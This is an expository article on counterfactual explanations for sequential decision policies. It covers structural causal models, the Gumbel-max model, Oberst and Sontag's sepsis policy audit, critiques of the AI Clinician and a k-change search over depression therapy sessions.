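# Counterfactual explanations of sequential decision policies

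## What it means to explain a sequence of decisions by changing it

A counterfactual explanation explains a result by describing a change that would have led to a different result. When the result came from a series of decisions, such as a course of medical treatment, the explanation is that the same case would have ended better if the decision maker had acted differently at one or more specific points. The decision maker may be a doctor, a computer program that has learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), or an AI agent carrying out a task. Methods for computing such explanations are fairly recent. They combine older work on explaining single automated decisions with the mathematical theory of cause and effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed.

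### Explaining a single decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the single-decision form of counterfactual explanation as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In its example, a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. She learns nothing about how the scoring program works, but she has something she can check, dispute or work toward.

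To compute such a statement, one takes the trained model *f*, the person's data *x* and the desired score *y′*, and searches for altered data *x′* that minimize

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The first term pulls the score toward the target, with a weight λ that rises until the score is near enough. The second term, a distance, keeps the altered person close to the real one. The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then looked for the change that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. For a student with a prior grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39, two distances gave different answers, both correct about the network. Plain squared distance mainly cut the grade-point average, to 1.5. A distance that divides each change by how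 much that feature usually varies left the grade-point average alone and lowered the exam score to 34.

The method contains no causal model, so it changes one feature as if the others would stay the same. Wachter and colleagues defend this by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and may be irrelevant to an applicant who wants to check her file for errors. They accept that a causal model might be useful to experts choosing an intervention, such as doctors.

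### Decisions that follow one another

Doctors treating a patient over several weeks make a sequence of decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) extends counterfactual explanations to such sequences. If the patient has not improved, the explanation should show how changing a small number of actions, at most *k*, could have improved the prognosis.

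A different drug in week two changes the patient's condition in week three, so nobody can alter one entry in the record and hold the rest fixed, as they could with a loan form. Chance also affects every step, since the same drug may work on one occasion and fail on another. Claiming that the patient would have recovered therefore requires an assumption about how chance would have played out in a history that never happened. The reasons for a decision may also involve earlier events and later goals. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated agent that turns right because it picked up a blue key some steps earlier and is now heading for the blue lock.

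The usual model of such a process is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the process is in some state (say, a patient's vital signs, sorted into ranges) and the decision maker picks an action (a drug, a dose, or nothing). The process then moves at random to a new state *s′*, with probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that depend only on the current state *s* and action *a*. Each step has a numerical reward, and the outcome is the sum of the rewards. A policy is the rule a person or program uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one recorded run, with its states, actions and rewards in order.

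Although an MDP is enough for planning ahead, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that it is not enough to determine whether a particular patient would have recovered under a different action. The transition probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives only how often patients in a given state recover under a given action.

A structural causal model, or SCM, supplies what is missing by separating the rule from the luck. It computes each variable with a fixed function of its causes and a hidden noise term. For an MDP the function is

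*S*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *U*ₜ),

where *S* is the state, *A* the action and *U*ₜ the noise at step *t*. All the randomness sits in *U*ₜ, so once its value is known the next state follows with certainty. In Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the noise stands for whatever the decision maker does not see, such as a patient's DNA. They also write a shop's inventory this way: today's stock depends on yesterday's stock, on whether the manager reordered, and on hidden terms for customer demand and handling errors. To ask what would have happened with a different order is to keep that day's demand and change the order.

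This form of SCM assumes that the noise behind the next state did not influence the choice of action. If it did, even average outcomes estimated from the records are misleading. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic in which physicians give the better of two treatments only to the oldest fifth of patients, who are too old to recover under either. The clinic's records show no recoveries under the better treatment and some under the worse one.

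### Replaying an episode

Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, which he named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened, keeping only the values that could have produced the recorded result, each with its updated probability.
2. Replace the recorded action with the alternative.
3. Recompute the result with the inferred noise.

If the same procedure skips the inference and draws fresh noise instead, it predicts what taking the action would do in general, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out. This is an interventional prediction. With the inference included, the procedure gives a counterfactual prediction of what would have happened in this episode, given what did occur. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" calls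 for an interventional prediction, and "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" calls for a counterfactual one.

For a whole episode, the inference runs separately at each time step. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) describes the result as a counterfactual MDP, with the same states and actions as the original but new transition probabilities at each step. If the replay is in the recorded state and takes the recorded action, the recorded next state follows with certainty, because the same noise goes into the same function. For other state-action pairs, the probabilities shift by an amount that depends on the SCM. An algorithm can then search the counterfactual MDP for the fewest action changes that would have led to a better outcome.

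### One patient, two treatments

The difficulty arises even with a single decision. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, 50 percent of patients given treatment A recover, compared with 70 percent of those given treatment B. One patient received A and died. Would B have saved this patient?

The interventional prediction for B is 0.7, but it does not take into account this patient's death, which shows that the patient was not among the half who recover under A.

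Using that evidence requires an SCM. In a simple one, each patient has a hidden number *U*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which can be thought of as the severity of the illness. The patient recovers under A if *U* is below 0.5, and under B if *U* is below 0.7. This patient died under A, so *U* lies between 0.5 and 1. Under B, the same patient would have recovered if *U* lies between 0.5 and 0.7. That range covers 0.2 of the remaining 0.5, so the counterfactual probability of recovery is 0.4.

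Now suppose the rule for A stays the same, but patients recover under B if their *U* is above 0.3. B still has a 70 percent recovery rate, so no trial could distinguish this model from the other. But the patient's *U* is above 0.5, so in this model B would certainly have saved the patient.

The two models differ in which patients respond to which treatment. Each patient would recover under both treatments, only under B, only under A, or under neither. Let *c* be the share who would recover only under A. Given *c*, the trial results determine the other three shares, and the counterfactual answer is 0.4 + 2*c*, where *c* can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3.

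| Assumption | Both | Only B | Only A (*c*) | Neither | Chance that B would have saved the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who recovers under A would also recover under B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Responses to A and B are unrelated | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| *c* is as large as the trial allows | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

Tian and Pearl (2013, originally from 2000) give the general formulas for this range in *Probabilities of Causation* and prove that its limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without adding an assumption. Monotonicity, the assumption in the top row, narrows the range to the single value 0.4. They also give a check, combining trial data with ordinary records, that can refute monotonicity but cannot establish it. The assumption would be false for a drug to which a few patients are allergic. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual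 Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call monotonicity plausible but untestable, which is slightly too strong given that check.

This is non-identifiability, in which several causal models fit the same data but give different counterfactual predictions. A trial of ten million patients would estimate the 0.5 and the 0.7 precisely but would not narrow the range from 0.4 to 1, because no patient receives both treatments for the same illness at the same moment. Lally and colleagues distinguish this causal uncertainty, which more data does not reduce, from statistical uncertainty, which it does.

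Knowing the mechanism would settle the matter. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013), first presented in 1994, gives an example. Bob makes the same choice as Ann about parties nine times out of ten, and tonight both are absent. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If he sometimes misses a party she attends because he is ill or busy, the probability is 90 percent. If he always does the opposite of what she does when he is angry with her, and otherwise does the same, the probability is 100 percent, because his absence tonight shows that he is not angry.

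With more than two possible outcomes, SCMs that fit the same data can disagree completely about what would have happened under another action. Oberst and Sontag take four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under a second. The first action was taken and led to outcome 2. They build two SCMs that reproduce all eight probabilities and differ only in how they order the outcomes along the range of *U*. The second action would certainly have led to outcome 3 according to one SCM, and to outcome 4 according to the other. Outcome 3 looks like an odd answer, because switching to the second action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, but no data can rule it out.

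The room for disagreement grows quickly with the size of the process. The four kinds of patient are the four ways of assigning one of two results to each of two treatments. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) counts 3⁶ = 729 such response patterns at every step of a process with three states and two actions. Most researchers have avoided the problem by assuming a particular SCM, usually the Gumbel-max model, explained below with the sepsis case.

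### What an explanation can change

Changing past actions is one of three options. Another is to change what the agent saw. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), for example, looks for the smallest change to a video-game screen that makes a game-playing agent choose a different move.

The remaining option is to change the policy itself. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (Deshmukh et al., 2023) starts with a trained policy and a target for its average total reward, which may be above or below the current level. Its method, COUNTERPOL, adjusts the policy to reduce the gap to the target plus a penalty for departing from the original action probabilities. A strong penalty would stop the policy short of a distant target, so every few updates the method resets the comparison to the current policy, which lets it move away from the original in small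 stages. *BXRL* (2026), which adapts the method to particular habits of a policy, gives a hypothetical example in which a driving policy must shift probability from "faster" to "slower" when a vehicle is close ahead, and hardly change otherwise, to cut a measure of collision behavior from 0.7 to 0.1. Several equally small changes may reach the same target. COUNTERPOL scores each candidate policy on fresh episodes, which makes its predictions interventional. It has no past episode to replay, so the problem of the two treatments does not arise.

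These options mostly answer different questions. Changing past actions explains why an outcome occurred. For example, a patient got worse, and a different dose on the third day would have prevented it. This doesn't explain why the doctor or program chose the original dose. Changing what the agent saw addresses that choice and need not involve the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between earlier work on why an agent picked one action over another and its own search for actions that would have led to better outcomes.

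A method can also alter past actions to explain a choice rather than an outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes one such method, RACCER-Rewind, which changes an agent's past actions until the agent reaches a state where its policy makes a different decision. It is therefore worth asking of any method both what it alters and what it is meant to explain. The cases that follow mostly alter past actions to explain an outcome.

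### Faithful and actionable

A faithful explanation of an outcome is right about how the episode would have gone, while a faithful explanation of a policy is right about how the policy behaves. Wachter and colleagues say that their statements concern only what a model predicts, which need not match reality. The loan applicant may be told correctly that the scoring program would approve her if her income were £45,000 and nothing else changed. This can still mislead her if she can earn that much only by changing jobs and the program marks down new employees.

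The two kinds of claim also differ in how they can be checked. A researcher with access to a learned policy can give it the altered input and see which action it picks. A claim about a patient's alternative history has no such test because, as Oberst and Sontag remark, we cannot go back in time. In a simulator, however, the experimenter can store the noise and run the episode again. This is one reason so much of the field's evidence comes from simulations, which limits how far it applies to hospitals.

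An explanation is actionable if it names changes that the decision maker could have made and can use in later decisions. Many correct explanations name changes that the decision maker could not have made. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, the changes computed for two of the five law students included a change of race, which is useful as evidence of bias in the model but not as advice. In the AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin shows a chess position that differs little from the one on the board but in which a different move would be best. No sequence of legal moves leads from one position to the other. Explanations that change past actions have an advantage here because they can be limited to actions that were available at the time.

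They are more open to objection on the second half, use in later decisions, because a replay depends on chance events that nobody could have foreseen. In the model in the bottom row of the table, everyone who dies under B would have recovered under A. If a patient received B and died, the explanation "A would have saved this patient" is therefore true. But a doctor who concluded from it that the next patient should get A would lower that patient's chance of recovery from 0.7 to 0.5. Lally and colleagues give a small MDP with the same feature. One action is the best choice in every state when planning ahead, yet after a particular observed step, the other action would have been better in the starting state.

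## A sepsis treatment policy that looked better than it was

A 2019 paper by Oberst and Sontag is the founding example of auditing a learned policy by replaying episodes. The paper studies the treatment of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can be fatal. In intensive care, doctors support a septic patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. They adjust both doses many times, and the hospital records each change. A program can learn a treatment policy from those records, but evaluating the policy is much harder because trying it on patients could kill some of them.

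One safeguard is to have a doctor read patient records alongside the new policy's recommendations and judge whether they seem reasonable. Oberst and Sontag objected that this is slow and that disagreement alone doesn't reveal a mistake, because doctors would learn nothing from a policy that always agreed with them. They proposed replaying every recorded episode under the new policy and showing the doctor those that ended very differently in the replay. To test whether this would expose a bad policy, they used a simulator to create one they knew was bad.

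### A policy built to fail

Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Each sign takes a few values, such as low, normal and high. At every step the patient can receive any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and is discharged once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose more likely to fluctuate. The reward is +1 for discharge, −1 for death, and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

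Oberst and Sontag used the best policy for the simulator to stand in for the doctors. They computed it with full knowledge of how the simulator worked, including which patients had diabetes. To vary the records, they added a 5 percent chance of a random alternative action at each step. They then recorded 1,000 patients.

Then they removed glucose and diabetes from the records and learned a new policy from what remained. They built an MDP by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, and computed its optimal policy. They assumed that any action missing from the records for a given state was fatal there, which kept the new policy from choosing anything the simulated doctors had never tried in that state. With two variables missing and only 1,000 patients to learn from, the new policy should do worse than the nearly ideal one that produced the data.

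Off-policy evaluation is the standard way to judge such a policy without using it. It estimates how well one policy would do from data gathered under another. Oberst and Sontag tried two versions. Weighted importance sampling reuses the recorded rewards, but gives each episode more weight the likelier its actions were under the new policy compared with the old one. The model-based version runs the new policy in the learned MDP and averages the rewards. They repeated the whole experiment 100 times, with these average results (the ranges cover 95 percent of the repetitions):

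| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, actual reward | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| New policy, importance sampling on the training episodes | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| New policy, importance sampling on 1,000 other episodes | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
| New policy, run in the learned MDP | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
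| New policy, actual reward | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

The new policy was much worse than the old one, although it looked much better. The importance sampling ranges were at least wide enough to make a careful analyst suspicious. On fresh episodes with glucose hidden, the importance sampling range covered nearly the whole scale from −1 to 1, so the estimate was almost worthless. The model-based estimate was more dangerous because its range was narrower and lay entirely above the old policy's reward.

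The right-hand column shows that even with every variable visible, the new policy was worse than the old one and the learned MDP overestimated its performance. The problem can therefore arise without hidden glucose, the usual explanation for this case. Making every variable visible also raises the number of states to learn about from 144 to 1,440, with data from the same 1,000 patients. Oberst and Sontag list hidden variables and small samples among the possible causes, but say they cannot determine how much each contributed.

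### From one average to a claim about each patient

An estimate of 0.81 gives a doctor nothing to check. Oberst and Sontag therefore split the estimated gain into one term per recorded episode. Write τ for a recorded episode, *R*(τ) for its total reward, *u* for the noise in the SCM, and τ*(*u*) for the episode that the new policy would have produced with that noise. The expected difference in reward between the new policy and the old one is then

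δ = average over recorded episodes τ of { E[*R*(τ*(*u*)) | τ] − *R*(τ) },

where the inner expectation runs over the noise values that could have produced τ. This works because the noise has the same distribution whichever policy is in use. Drawing the noise afresh is equivalent to drawing an episode under the old policy and then drawing noise consistent with that episode. If a patient died and every replay ends in discharge, that patient contributes +2.

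The average δ is the same for every SCM that reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities, but the individual terms depend on the assumed SCM. In the earlier table of treatments A and B, switching everyone from A to B raises recovery from 50 to 70 percent in every row. The switch harms nobody in the top row, but in the bottom row it saves half of all patients and kills three in ten.

This also means that the counterfactual average cannot correct errors in the MDP. If the MDP's transition probabilities are wrong, the replays are generated from those same wrong probabilities. In the sepsis experiment, the average reward over the replays was about as optimistic as the model-based estimate, so the counterfactual method had no benefit for anyone who looked only at that average.

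### Choosing a causal model for many outcomes

The individual terms require an SCM, and a patient's next state has many possible values instead of two. Oberst and Sontag first set down a condition that they thought a sensible SCM should meet, which they call counterfactual stability. Suppose that the recorded action gives outcome *j* the probability *p*ⱼ, that the alternative action gives it *p*′ⱼ, and that outcome *i* occurred. The condition allows the counterfactual outcome to be some other outcome *j* only if

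*p*′ⱼ / *p*ⱼ > *p*′ᵢ / *p*ᵢ.

In other words, the result can change to *j* only if switching the action made *j* more likely relative to the outcome that actually happened. With two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity, so for the patient who died under treatment A it gives the answer in the top row, a 0.4 chance that B would have saved them.

Their example with four outcomes, in which two SCMs that fit the same data disagreed completely, shows what the condition settles:

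| Outcome | *p* (first action) | *p*′ (second action) | *p*′ / *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both SCMs divide the range of *U* from 0 to 1 into consecutive intervals, one for each outcome, so observing outcome 2 means *U* is between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the second action, values of *U* in that range produce outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3.

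Stability rules out outcomes 1 and 3, whose ratios are below that of outcome 2, but it does not determine how the probability is divided between outcomes 2 and 4. The ordering 1, 2, 4, 3 satisfies the condition for these two actions and makes outcome 4 certain, while another SCM can be built that also satisfies it and makes outcome 2 certain. Getting a single probability for each outcome therefore requires a further assumption.

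Oberst and Sontag supply one with the Gumbel-max model. It selects the next state as

*S*′ = the *j* with the largest value of log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ,

where each *g*ⱼ is an independent random draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log *u*ⱼ) from a uniform number *u*ⱼ between 0 and 1. Statisticians have long used this formula as a trick for sampling, because it picks each outcome *j* with probability exactly *p*ⱼ. Oberst and Sontag treat it as the causal mechanism itself: if the action changes, the probabilities change and the *g*ⱼ stay as they were. A rival outcome can then overtake the observed one only if its log-probability rose by more, which is the stability condition.

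The model is mathematically the same as a race, and the race makes the arithmetic easier. Outcome *j* arrives after a random time, exponentially distributed with rate *p*ⱼ, so that likelier outcomes tend to arrive sooner. The first to arrive becomes the next state. (The arrival time is e^(−*g*ⱼ)/*p*ⱼ, and the earliest arrival has the largest log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ.) A change of action multiplies each arrival time by *p*ⱼ/*p*′ⱼ. For the example, the calculation goes as follows:

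1. Outcome 2 arrived first, at some time *t*. The four rates add up to 1, so *t* has an exponential distribution with rate 1, whichever outcome won.
2. Under the second action, outcome 2 still arrives at *t*. Outcome 1 never arrives, and outcome 3 arrives later than it did before. Outcome 4 arrives 2.5 times sooner, so it wins if its original arrival time was below 2.5*t*.
3. Outcome 4 had not arrived by time *t*, since outcome 2 won. The chance that it stayed away for a further 1.5*t* is e^(−0.2 × 1.5*t*) = e^(−0.3*t*).
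4. Averaging this over *t* gives ∫ e^(−0.3*t*) e^(−*t*) d*t* = 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77.

Under the Gumbel-max model, the result would have stayed at outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and changed to outcome 4 with probability 0.23. The interventional prediction, shown in the *p*′ column of the table, assigns outcome 2 a probability of only 0.25.

Oberst and Sontag handle whole episodes by drawing samples instead of solving integrals. The simplest way to sample the noise after an observation is to draw a full set of *g*ⱼ, keep it if it produces the recorded next state, and otherwise draw again. A quicker way is to first draw the largest of the values log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ, which follows a standard Gumbel distribution. One assigns this maximum to the recorded outcome and draws the other values from Gumbel distributions cut off at the maximum. Subtracting log *p*ⱼ from each value recovers *g*ⱼ. To replay the step,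 one adds *g*ⱼ to the new log-probabilities and again takes the outcome with the largest sum.

No data can favor 0.77 over the other possible answers, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge this limit of their model. They knew of no other SCM that satisfies stability and can represent any set of probabilities, but they had not proved that none exists. Later researchers have instead computed the whole range of possible answers, as the section on grid, sepsis and aircraft models explains.

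### The patients who should have lived

Using the Gumbel-max model, Oberst and Sontag drew five replays under the new policy for each of the 1,000 simulated patients. They sorted the patients into nine groups by their actual outcome (death, discharge or neither) and their most common outcome in the replays. About a tenth of the patients had died but were discharged in most of their replays. If those replays were right, they would be the best argument for adopting the new policy. A doctor can also compare them with the patient's chart.

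Oberst and Sontag go through one such chart. The replays match the record up to step 2, where the new policy first chooses a different action. The new policy then stops treatment, and all five replays end in a quick discharge. But the chart includes glucose, which the data used for learning did not. This patient's glucose was dangerously low at several later steps, and the simulator never discharges a patient with abnormal glucose.

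Most patients have no diabetes and normal glucose, so in the records, patients whose heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen were normal usually went home when treatment stopped. The learned MDP therefore assigned a high chance of discharge after stopping treatment to every patient with those three signs normal, and the new policy stopped treating them.

The replay was unfaithful to the patient, who would not have gone home. It was faithful to the learned MDP, and a reviewer could use it for that reason: it turned an overoptimistic average into a prediction about one person, which the chart contradicted. The remedy it points to is also something a researcher can act on, namely to put glucose in the data and learn the policy again. (The right-hand column of the first table suggests that this would not have been enough.)

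This case is thin evidence that the method works. Oberst and Sontag had hidden glucose themselves and knew what to look for. They involved no clinicians and did not compare the method with reading the same number of charts chosen at random or by a simpler rule. The review also depended on glucose being recorded in the charts. If it had been missing there too, those hundred or so patients might have looked like patients the new policy would have saved.

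### The AI Clinician

Oberst and Sontag modeled their example on a real system, the AI Clinician, a policy for dosing fluids and vasopressors in sepsis that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Anthony Gordon, the paper's senior author, said in Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that doctors still disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, and that existing guidelines offer only general advice.

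*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the training data came from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues cut each stay into four-hour blocks and grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states. The 25 actions combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor, and the reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. According to *OVISS*, on the clinician-run review site The Bottom Line, they concluded that the policy's treatments were on average better than those of human clinicians. They based this conclusion on off-policy evaluation.

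Critics soon showed that such a result proves little. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, note that the same evaluation methods have given a high value to a policy of never giving drugs. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how importance sampling can produce this result. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so when a policy that always withholds it is evaluated, those patients' records get almost no weight and most of the deaths drop out of the average. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes another problem, which it credits to work from 2019. Among the sickest patients, the usual treatments have reliably poor results, so a rare treatment with a few lucky survivors can look better.

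After two synthetic examples, Oberst (2019) used the counterfactual method in his master's thesis, *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models*, to replay patient episodes under the AI Clinician's policy. But when he, Christina Ji and colleagues returned to the AI Clinician in 2020, they chose a simpler method that needs no SCM. They rebuilt the system from its published code, with 20,090 intensive-care admissions, and ran its policy forward in the learned MDP with fresh noise. This produced interventional predictions of what might happen to patients in the same state. They then compared these predictions with the full medical notes of two patients, one chosen because the recommended treatment was surprisingly aggressive and the other because the predicted outcome was surprisingly good.

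The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had stopped or nearly stopped her fluids and vasopressors, and she later went home in good condition. Patients in her state usually received 30 milliliters of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors. The AI Clinician's policy called for 848 milliliters and a substantial vasopressor dose, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of five simulated runs, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs and watch her for a while first.

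The second patient, who had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, died of respiratory failure. The policy recommended restricting fluids and vasopressors, and in all five simulated runs the patient was alive after 90 days. The MDP's state description contained no information about the tumor, so this is the same failure as in the hidden-glucose example, but with a real patient.

Ji and colleagues accept that two stories don't prove a system faulty, so they used them as leads and searched the whole dataset for causes. They found three problems:

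- The data preparation cut long stays off after 20 steps and recorded the patient's 90-day outcome as if it came next. The MDP therefore overestimated the chance that any patient, however ill, would leave at the next step.
- The policy favored treatments that few patients had received. In the bypass patient's state, the training data contained six patients who received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual one, 13 died. Across the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had chosen it an average of 6.4 times. In 99 of those states the usual practice was to give no vasopressors, but the policy recommended them in 87.
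- In the training data, 4.9 percent of the stays that ended in discharge and survival ended with the patient on vasopressors. In the simulated runs the figure was 52.8 percent. Four-hour blocks may be partly to blame, because a patient who received the drug only at the start of a block counts as having been on it throughout.

These findings are better evidence for the value of reading individual episodes than the simulated example is, since nobody planted the flaws. They also raise doubt about whether this kind of audit needs counterfactual replay. A replay agrees with the record until the policies diverge, which makes it easier for a doctor to compare the two, whereas a forward run may differ from the record through luck alone. But the forward run requires only the learned MDP, and it was enough to expose absurd predictions. None of these studies compared the two methods on the same records.

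### Sepsis policies since then

Researchers are still developing sepsis policies, and most still judge them from old records. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presented AI Clinician II and reported that it beat both the clinicians and the original AI Clinician on three off-policy estimates. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) rules out testing on live patients, and one of its measures is how often the policy agrees with clinicians. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) extended the field to policies that use language models, using data from patients in MIMIC-III and 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. It also relies on off-policy evaluation to estimate how good the policies are.

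Other studies have examined some of the flaws that Ji and colleagues identified. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared the usual four-hour time blocks with other lengths and found that shorter blocks did best. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial that did not involve sepsis, found that policies trained on regular time blocks adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular intervals. Evaluation on records divided into the same blocks could not detect this weakness.

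The recent work most similar to Oberst and Sontag's audit changes the policy's inputs instead of replaying what happened. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) took two policies trained on MIMIC-III and altered the patients' lactate, a blood measurement that rises in shock. Guidelines recommend more intensive treatment as lactate rises. One policy increased treatment by about 10 percent over the range. The other cut it by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels before partly restoring it. The policy that cut treatment had scored better on both standard measures. It matched the clinicians' doses more closely, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4.

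Anyone with the program can repeat this kind of test, so it can establish how a policy behaves, but the cause of the behavior is less certain. Ren and Liao attribute it to records of dying patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment to keep them comfortable, so that high lactate appeared alongside falling doses. The records don't label such decisions, and Ren and Liao followed the AI Clinician's data preparation, which already excludes some of the most obvious cases. Their measure of treatment also combines fluids and vasopressors, so the 15 percent drop may not be in vasopressors alone.

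There is little evidence from bedside use. The AI Clinician's developers planned to test it there in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a test in two British hospital trusts in which the system would run without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty, followed by a stage in which doctors would see them. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* reproduces the registry entry for the next study, which was planned to include 64 participants and finish in June 2023. The entry was last updated in February 2023, and the study's status is unknown.

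A later project, OVISS, learned a rule for when to add vasopressin to the usual first vasopressor. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that mortality was lower among patients whose care had matched the rule, and that bedside use is still being planned. Like the others, this comparison can mislead if those patients were less ill to begin with. A review from May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

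*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a randomized trial of a different form of case-by-case review. A generative AI system reviewed the care of all 180 sepsis patients in the intervention group and gave their physicians feedback at discharge. It compared each record with a fixed national protocol, so it could tell a physician which required step was missing, but not whether that step would have changed the outcome.

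## Depression therapy: which few sessions should have gone differently

In the sepsis audit, the alternative treatment came from a policy under evaluation. A therapist reviewing a case that went badly usually has no such policy to compare against. She wants to know which of her own decisions mattered, and there are too many alternatives to check one by one. Tsirtsis and colleagues published the first method for this search. Given one recorded episode, it finds the alternative with the best average outcome among those that change at most *k* actions. They tried it on records of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression, where each action is the theme of a weekly session.

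The change budget, *k*, keeps the alternative close to what happened, as the distance does in the loan example. It also keeps the explanation short enough to use. A therapist can think about three sessions that might have gone differently, but a list of eighteen new themes would describe a different therapy.

### Counting the changes

The search takes place in the counterfactual MDP for the recorded episode. Tsirtsis and colleagues compute its updated transition probabilities with the Gumbel-max model by drawing 1,000 samples of the noise at each step and counting how often each next state occurs.

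A policy that picks its action from the patient's current condition alone cannot stop after *k* changes. Each state is therefore expanded to a pair (*s*, *l*), where *s* is the patient's condition and *l* is the number of actions changed so far. The counter *l* goes up by one when the policy takes an action other than the recorded one, and otherwise stays the same. It does not affect the rewards or how the patient's condition develops.

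The task is then to find the policy with the highest average total reward over all replays, on the condition that

Σₜ 1[*a*′ₜ ≠ *a*ₜ] ≤ *k* in every replay.

Here *a*ₜ is the recorded action at step *t*, *a*′ₜ is the action in the replay, and the bracket equals 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The limit applies to each replay separately, so a policy limited to three changes cannot make five in one replay and one in another, even though the average is three.

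### Working backward from the last step

The method solves this by dynamic programming, which means solving the end of the problem first and reusing the answers. Let *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) be the highest average reward obtainable in the last *r* steps, starting from condition *s*, with at most *c* changes still allowed. Write *ā* for the recorded action at that step and *P* for the updated transition chances there. There are two options, to keep the recorded action or to switch to the best of the others:

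keep = *R*(*s*, *ā*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *ā*) *h*(*s′*, *r* − 1, *c*)

switch = max over *a* ≠ *ā* of { *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s′*, *r* − 1, *c* − 1) }

The sums run over the possible next conditions *s′*, and *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) is the larger of the two values. Switching uses up one change, so the second line continues with *c* − 1. If *c* is 0, keeping the recorded action is the only option. If no steps remain, *h* is 0. The algorithm fills in the values from the last step back to the first. At each point, the policy makes the choice that gave the larger value.

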